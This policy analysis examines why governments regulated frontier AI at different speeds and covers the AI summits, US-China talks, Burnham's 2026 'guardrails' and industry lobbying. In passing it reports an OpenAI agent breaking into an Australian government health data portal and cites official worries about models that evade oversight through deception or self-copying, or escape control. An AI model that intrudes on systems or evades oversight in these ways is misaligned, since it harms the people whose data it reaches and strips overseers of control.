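A draft bill is much less useful. Canada, the EU and South Korea all had one before ChatGPT was released. Canada's never became law, the EU's duties for AI models applied 976 days after the release, and South Korea's law applied after 1,149 days. China had no draft until four months after the release, but its rules took effect first. Lawmakers in the three slower jurisdictions had to reopen texts they had written for other kinds of AI.

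Existing regulators can delay a new law by giving ministers a reason not to write one. Britain in 2023 and India in 2025 both argued that their current laws and agencies were enough.

### The number of actors able to block a law

Three cases fit the idea that governments make law faster when fewer people can veto it. One person could sign Italy's order. China's rules were signed by the heads of seven bodies, all of whom answer to the same leadership. An American bill needs the support of both chambers of Congress, including 60 senators, and usually of the president.

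How easily a government can pass laws does not explain what happened in these cases. Britain's government has a huge majority but has not published a bill. The EU adopted the strictest law in the table, although this required agreement between Parliament and a qualified majority of 27 governments. Japan's minority government and South Korea's divided one both passed laws.

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), the political scientist George Tsebelis counted important labour laws in western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose coalition partners were further apart politically passed fewer of them, and that distance mattered more than the number of parties. Japanese and South Korean parties could agree because their AI laws required so little of companies. In Washington, under the same Senate rules, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar agreed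 easily on intimate images but not on frontier models.

### The weight of domestic AI companies

Whether a jurisdiction had AI companies to protect does not consistently explain how quickly it regulated. Some cases fit that explanation. Italy, which acted early against ChatGPT, had no domestic rival to it. France and Germany turned against binding rules for foundation models once they had Mistral and Aleph Alpha to protect, and the United States, which has most of the leading companies, has no federal law imposing such rules. Other cases do not fit. China has the second-largest AI industry and acted before almost everyone else, and California passed SB 53 although most of the American companies are based there. Japan and Canada had few frontier developers and still imposed no binding duties on them.

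Domestic companies seem to influence how strict a rule is more than when it arrives. They helped soften China's draft, and India's startups got the permission requirement dropped within two weeks. They can also speed a rule up, as companies waiting to launch chatbots did in China. In Britain, the pressure came largely from abroad, because ministers wanted American investment and good relations with Washington.

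### Triggering incidents

The bug of 20 March 2023 affected users in many countries, so their regulators' responses can be compared. Italy's regulator, the Garante, stopped the service. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the bug had exposed 687 Korean users and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for reporting it late. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April after a complaint, and Japan's regulator only warned OpenAI in June about collecting sensitive data. The bug explains why the Garante acted in March, but not why it went much further than the others.

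Incidents have had larger effects where officials had a remedy ready. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) found a similar pattern in congressional hearings after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did because an organised group of scientists and engineers was pressing for it. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) attributes part of South Korea's interest in AI regulation to incidents that alarmed the public. In one, the chatbot Iruda produced abusive remarks, and its developer withdrew it in early 2021. The incident contributed to years of proposals but did not produce a law.

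The events of 2026 may prove more effective. The sponsors of Kim's bill wrote that high-performance models had made threats to national security real, and Japanese officials wanted powers for cases where a model escapes control and its developer ignores them. The reports do not show whether the attack on Hugging Face changed anyone's mind. Congress passed no federal law in response to the attack, though it had a detailed bill before it within two weeks.

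### The kind of harm

The strongest evidence comes from countries that dealt with both kinds of harm. In late August 2024, South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing sexual deepfakes of women and girls on a large scale. On 26 September, the National Assembly voted to make even viewing such images a crime. Argument over the AI Basic Act had begun years before that Assembly was elected. In the United States, the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and it became law 11 months after its introduction. Britain banned the sharing of intimate deepfakes in a 2023 law but still has no bill on frontier AI.

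Sexual deepfakes have victims whom lawmakers can meet, and most countries already had laws on privacy and sexual offences that they could extend. To address catastrophic risk, lawmakers have to define dangerous capabilities, set a threshold and find people able to test models, all to prevent something that has never happened. They also face the objection that a rival country will get ahead. Content rules are quick partly because officials can use existing powers, but it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of having identifiable victims.

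The EU partly contradicts the pattern. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the duties on systemic risk applied a year before the duty to label AI-generated content. Britain is also a difficult case because its government has said more than most about catastrophic risk but has not legislated on it.

The type of harm also does not explain why the EU and South Korea have any binding rules on catastrophic risk. The reason may be that both were already working on a broad AI law, so lawmakers could add a section on the most powerful models without seeking support for a separate bill. Canada was doing the same when its parliamentary session ended. Britain, Japan and India had no such bill to add to. California had none either, but it adopted binding rules through SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before South Korea's Act.

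## Summits, bilateral talks and the search for an international agreement

A national AI law binds only the companies a government can reach. Developers who want pacing say one country cannot slow down alone, because companies elsewhere would carry on and the danger would remain. Both the staff letter of July 2026 and Amodei's September essay called for international coordination for this reason. Accidents can also cross borders, as when Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, ran its systems.

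Governments have responded with four global summits, new UN bodies and talks between the United States and China, but none of these has limited how fast anyone may develop AI.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, the first after Bletchley, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to set thresholds in it above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

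No other summit text comes as close to a pause, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also issued a statement in Seoul. They described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, naming models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign. Ten governments and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

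France hosted the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit gave jobs, energy use and investment as much attention as safety, and President Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement. They praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, "noted" the companies' commitments and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning mainly false and misleading content, but set no thresholds for severe risk. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

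The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech there. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two governments appeared to object for nearly opposite reasons, but British ministers were also trying to stay close to the Trump administration, so their stated reason may not have been the only one.

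*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the same shift at the June 2025 G7 summit in Canada, where leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" and hardly discussed the most advanced models. Shamir and Khullar suggest that rapid progress in AI may explain the shift, because governments that saw how much AI could do began to compete for the benefits. This is plausible, but the change of US president is a simpler explanation for part of the shift.

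India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries signed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. They agreed that AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" and mentioned voluntary, industry-led measures. Altman told the summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

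| Summit | Who signed | How the text describes severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the US and Britain | No severe risk named; concern about "information integrity" |
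| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | No severe risk named; AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

The summit declarations became vaguer as more countries signed, which is common in diplomacy. The larger number of signatories does not fully explain why the word "catastrophic" disappeared, because China and the United States had both accepted it in 2023. The host writes the first draft, and Sunak had campaigned for that language in a way that Macron and Modi did not.

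### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI in August 2025, along with an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel may summarise research but not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

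Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026 and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. Jack Clark of Anthropic had addressed the Council in 2023, but this time the companies sent their chief executives. The Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, and they differ on the UN's role. President Xi has urged the UN to take the lead in regulating AI, according to Free Press Journal. Trump told the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

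### The American and Chinese accounts of their talks

American and Chinese officials met once under Biden to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

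During that visit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept "AI".

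The difference in name matters little because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Neither announcement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would respond on each side.

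玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested an agenda for the China-US AI talks in November. The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The commentary also proposed involving more countries. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the account that his state could begin cooperating while Washington moved slowly.

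On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This was more ambitious than the September text. Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

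The next day, Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ in scope, since many military decisions are not major. VOA found that neither government had put the agreement in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. By contrast, both governments published Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

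It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the caption to an opinion piece by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. On 3 December, Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have met about them at the APEC summit. Officials may have met on 27 November without announcing it, but neither government is known to have published an outcome.

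Disputes over chips also complicate the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, which would mean the talks depend on an advantage that China is trying to remove.

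China has made a similar arrangement with Australia. Their prime ministers agreed in November to hold a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use, according to United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* (2026).

### Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026

In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD asking for a multinational treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". Warnings from Anthropic researchers had alarmed him. The Cabinet Office responded by praising the AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

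Burnham, who had been in office since July, went further on 30 November. He told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Amodei and Altman published their essays the same day, but Burnham was drawing on a letter in which AISI had briefed him on the growing risks. He asked the institute to publish it that afternoon.

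The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's main points. AISI wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said it "remain[ed] highly uncertain". It said more firmly that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems.

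The *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI sells no AI products, so its warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than one from Anthropic or OpenAI. But the institute depends on companies for much of what it knows about their internal work, and the quoted passages give no probability or date for a loss of control.

Burnham had consulted the companies as well. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asking what they saw in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to call Altman in the following days. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants urgent international agreement:

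1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 includes the world's largest economies, among them the United States, China and the EU. He acknowledged that the world could not wait a year to act. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before this year's G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

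At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He pointed to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not identified them. He added that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* notes that he gave no breakdown, so the rise may partly reflect better detection or more willingness to report.

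The government promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would impose binding duties on organisations that might be attacked, but would not regulate how companies train frontier models. Burnham "asked" those companies to be transparent and responsible and offered to have AISI evaluate their models. He did not propose a pause, a government power to block a model or a date for the frontier AI bill that Labour had promised in 2024.

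His second and third guardrails overlap with Amodei's proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. Burnham emphasised the danger of recursive self-improvement most, but none of the four guardrails matches Amodei's proposed speed limit on it. Under these guardrails, a company could be open about its risks and admit independent experts while still automating its research as fast as it liked.

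In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI before release, according to the British radio station Gaydio. Testing was voluntary, so AISI could not require Anthropic to take part. At about the same time, Anthropic was asking governments to make outside evaluation compulsory.

The first news reports of Burnham's statement quoted no company accepting his request and no other government endorsing the Compact. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted his position with Trump's rejection of guardrails in September. The EU is a more likely supporter than the US, since von der Leyen offered in September to work with Britain on testing and verification.

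The G20 normally works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, but its members can act without Washington. In Johannesburg in November 2025, they adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. A Manchester Compact without the United States, however, would leave out the government with the most power over the leading developers. Trump's position is not entirely settled. According to Mint, he told Fox News after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations. That same week, he promised to oppose global ones.

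### What an enforceable agreement would have to verify

If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was not cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a vast secret germ-weapons programme.

Large training runs are easier to find than laboratories because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need

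10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With servers and cooling, these chips might draw around 45 megawatts, so inspectors could look for the power supply as well as the chips. A developer violating an agreement could spread the same training over a year and use only about 8,000 chips. Newer chips would reduce both numbers.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check from outside. A data centre where AI agents are designing a successor may use no more electricity than one where they answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to see what the agents were doing, and neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's officials observe its best laboratories.

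| What inspectors would check | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips are | American export licences; a chip-location bill that may soon pass | An agreed count of chips in both countries, including Chinese-made ones |
| What the chips are doing | Proposals for data centres that can run models but not train them | Working equipment that both governments trust |
| What a model can do | Tests by AISI and the American centre; the EU's legal power to evaluate models | Tests accepted by both the US and China |
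| How companies use AI in their own research | Embedded evaluators, by invitation | A legal right of entry, and an equivalent in China |
| Whether a serious incident has occurred | Reporting duties in the EU and some American states; the planned US–China channel | A shared definition and proof that the channel works |
| What follows a breach | Each country's own penalties | Any agreed international penalty |

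Most of the working measures are national or voluntary. The most developed measure involving both the United States and China is the incident channel, which would mainly help one side convince the other that an AI intrusion was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Until Congress requires such reports, what the US government can tell China will depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

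## What industry statements change in policy debates

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them, so those companies' public statements have unusual influence. A warning can draw officials' attention to a danger, and company staff can supply the expertise and wording for a law. A call for regulation can also persuade people because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, though this also leads opponents to look for a hidden motive.

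### Putting a risk on the agenda

The 2023 extinction statement most clearly affected what leaders talked about. Sunak and von der Leyen quoted it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debate over extreme risks, notes that the issue had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit.

AI companies also use their influence over the agenda to argue against regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to influence American policy, and they mentioned it more often than any other method. Many of their examples were arguments against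 strict rules, such as the claim that the United States must win an AI race with China. Executives still make that argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Congress in writing in early December 2026 that America "must win the global AI competition", according to the L.A. Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

One expert thought that companies' own safety policies and their White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 supports this view, since it mainly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of framework the biggest ones already had.

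Some critics think the extinction warnings changed the agenda for the worse. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracted from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read headlines about either present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

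Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance.

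The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. Government departments have limited staff, so a warning could take staff away from other work even if it didn't change public opinion. The House of Lords committee that complained about the government's shift towards high-stakes risks had a similar worry.

### Supplying expertise and draft text

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 led to changes in that bill, and the company has since written its own bill for Congress. Legislators need some such help, because few of them know what a test of a frontier model can detect. But a company that knows more than the officials it advises can also mislead them or steer them towards rules that suit it.

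Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in written public comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test sample, about four in five of the citations it extracted matched ones that people had marked by hand.

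Researchers who compared comments of equal length found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

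Citation counts can miss a company's main advantage, which is that it can describe unpublished results from its own models that nobody else can check. It can also do this in private. In 13 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named advocacy, including dinners and closed meetings with officials, as an important channel of industry influence. Wei and colleagues add that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have data that officials lack.

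Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied how the press describes corporate influence on AI regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies may capture regulation and marked 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common involved shaping how people discuss AI, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Companies and governments often justified these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and the total depends on which articles they chose and what reporters considered news.

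### Speaking against one's own interest

In September 2026, von der Leyen said that if developers were clear about the danger, leaders should be too. She was treating the source of the warning as evidence. Companies normally play down the dangers of their products, so a company that emphasises them seems more believable, but this reasoning fails if the warning also helps the company.

Some commentators see possible business reasons for AI companies to want a slower pace. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the companies might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also help them strategically. A company could have either motive and still be sincerely concerned.

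General statements also take little effort. Altman replied to Amodei's September essay in a few sentences, including a promise to admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis quickly endorsed pacing too, according to TechRadar. That summer he had proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

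A company's position on a specific bill is more informative than its general support for regulation, because the bill could bind the company. OpenAI moved from general to specific support on 9 September 2026, when it endorsed four pending California bills as well as mandatory national rules, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in Malone News, a newsletter critical of such rules as a gift to large companies.

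| Developer | General statements | Positions on specific measures | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing agency, 2023; pacing and mandatory national rules, 2026 | Sought narrower EU rules; opposed SB 1047; did not endorse SB 53; supported the rewritten RAISE Act; endorsed four California bills in 2026 | Conflict in 2024; closer since late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023; federal transparency standard, 2025; pacing and a power to halt models, 2026 | Withheld support from SB 1047 until it changed, then cautiously favoured it; endorsed SB 53; supported the rewritten RAISE Act; drafted a federal bill | Mostly match; its draft would override some state laws, while Amodei would leave stricter ones in place in most areas |
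| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement, backed pacing and proposed a FINRA-style body | Sought narrower EU rules; opposed SB 1047 unless amended; signed the EU Code of Practice | Conflict over SB 1047; match on the Code |
| Microsoft | Endorsed a licensing framework, 2023; asked for safety laws and mandatory incident reports, 2026 | Sought narrower EU rules; signed the EU Code | Mixed |
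| Meta | Signed the voluntary commitments of 2023 and the White House Accord of 2026 | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU Code; called SB 53 a positive step | Match: it accepts voluntary promises and resists stricter duties |
| xAI | Musk signed the 2023 pause letter | Musk favoured SB 1047 but lobbied against Trump's June 2026 order; xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code | Match on SB 1047; conflict over the order |

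A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written, so a mismatch does not prove hypocrisy. But OpenAI and Anthropic were more comfortable with a duty to disclose than with an official's power to judge whether a model was safe. Both supported New York's law only after legislators had removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which leaves each company to design its own safety plan. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Amodei's 2026 proposals go further, because they would let the government overrule his company's judgement.

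Trade associations make the companies' positions harder to determine. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. A company can support regulation in a speech while its association works against a bill, and outsiders rarely know what the company told the association to do.

### Giving opponents a reason to attack

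David Sacks doubted Anthropic's motives long before the pacing essays. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker. In September 2026 he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which he told Amodei and Altman to slow down without demanding regulation in return. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that their essays were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

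The attacks' effect on legislation is harder to document than the attacks themselves. Coxon's resignation helped start Senate talks, which reportedly stalled over how far the bill should go. Nobody has shown that suspicion of Anthropic changed a senator's mind. That suspicion may still make company support less useful to a bill's sponsors, since opponents can present Anthropic's endorsement as proof that the bill serves Anthropic.

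### The charge of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources and regulators know less than the companies do. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

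Sacks made an argument about costs on 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that the leading models use about 10^27 operations in training, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover models trained with

10^25 ÷ 10^27 = 1%

as much computing power. Smaller developers would then have to pay for safeguards meant for the most advanced systems, and richer competitors could absorb the cost more easily. The burden is heaviest where costs are fixed, meaning that they do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose that an annual audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $5 million. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

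Large companies have gained from such rules before. According to Malone News, Chicago's biggest meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress strengthened inspection in 1906, the meatpackers persuaded it to keep paying the inspectors from public funds, while their smaller competitors had to meet new requirements. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

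Anthropic's critics think it is better placed than those companies were. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that the industry does not need to capture the rules because it writes them. Townhall points out that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, also funds groups that promoted Coxon's warning. Sacks says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as a candidate for embedded access, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If these critics are right, Anthropic could help write a law, comply with it easily and then be assessed by evaluators with ties to it, while a start-up with a better idea ran out of money.

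Developers of open-weight models have a separate objection, similar to Meta's objection to SB 1047. Closed developers would have to spend some money and time to comply with a law that required them to monitor customers, fix safeguards or withdraw a model after release, but the same law could stop open releases altogether. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

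*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups other than AI companies might also capture a central regulator. Licensed professions, for example, could lobby it to require that one of their members review any AI output that competes with their work. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to Amodei's essay on similar grounds, complaining that Amodei wrote at length about how to align AI but never addressed how to align the officials who would control it.

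### Replies to the charge

The argument about fixed costs is weakest against the detailed framework that Anthropic published in June, which has revenue and spending tests as well as a compute threshold. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt, however large its model. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they would cost Anthropic more than a small competitor. Amodei's November outline is less detailed, and Sacks's objection would apply again if a law kept the compute threshold without the financial tests.

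One expert told Wei and colleagues that regulation is not a barrier to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps small companies out. This argument holds for the largest models but not for a model trained with 10^25 operations, which costs far less.

Financial limits do not help Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. The reply to the open-model objection has to be about danger. If a downloadable model turned out to help people make biological weapons, nobody could recall it, which is a reason to test it more strictly before release. A law could still treat open models unfairly by requiring a safeguard that only a closed developer can provide, instead of setting a limit on risk and letting developers choose how to meet it.

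Governments can use both liability and regulation. The EU will have both from 9 December 2026, when its stricter product liability rules begin (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Townhall would rather rely on liability, because damages increase with the harm a product does. It complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, though his November essay did.

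Companies that wanted rules only to hinder rivals would have little reason to delay their own products. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic, besides postponing the training of its next model, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei says his company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, or circumstances force its decision.

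Regulation also has supporters who do not sell frontier models, including Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Some safety groups share backers with Anthropic, as Townhall points out, but this does not show that the company's profits motivate them. Tallinn, one of those backers, helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed.

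Researchers who study capture mostly worry that industry influence will make rules too weak, the opposite of what Sacks describes. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most of their interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought AI developers were not yet seeking such protection because their products had not yet succeeded commercially. That reason, given in early 2024, is outdated now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

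### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million that year, more than four times as much as the two combined, though its total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety. Wei and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

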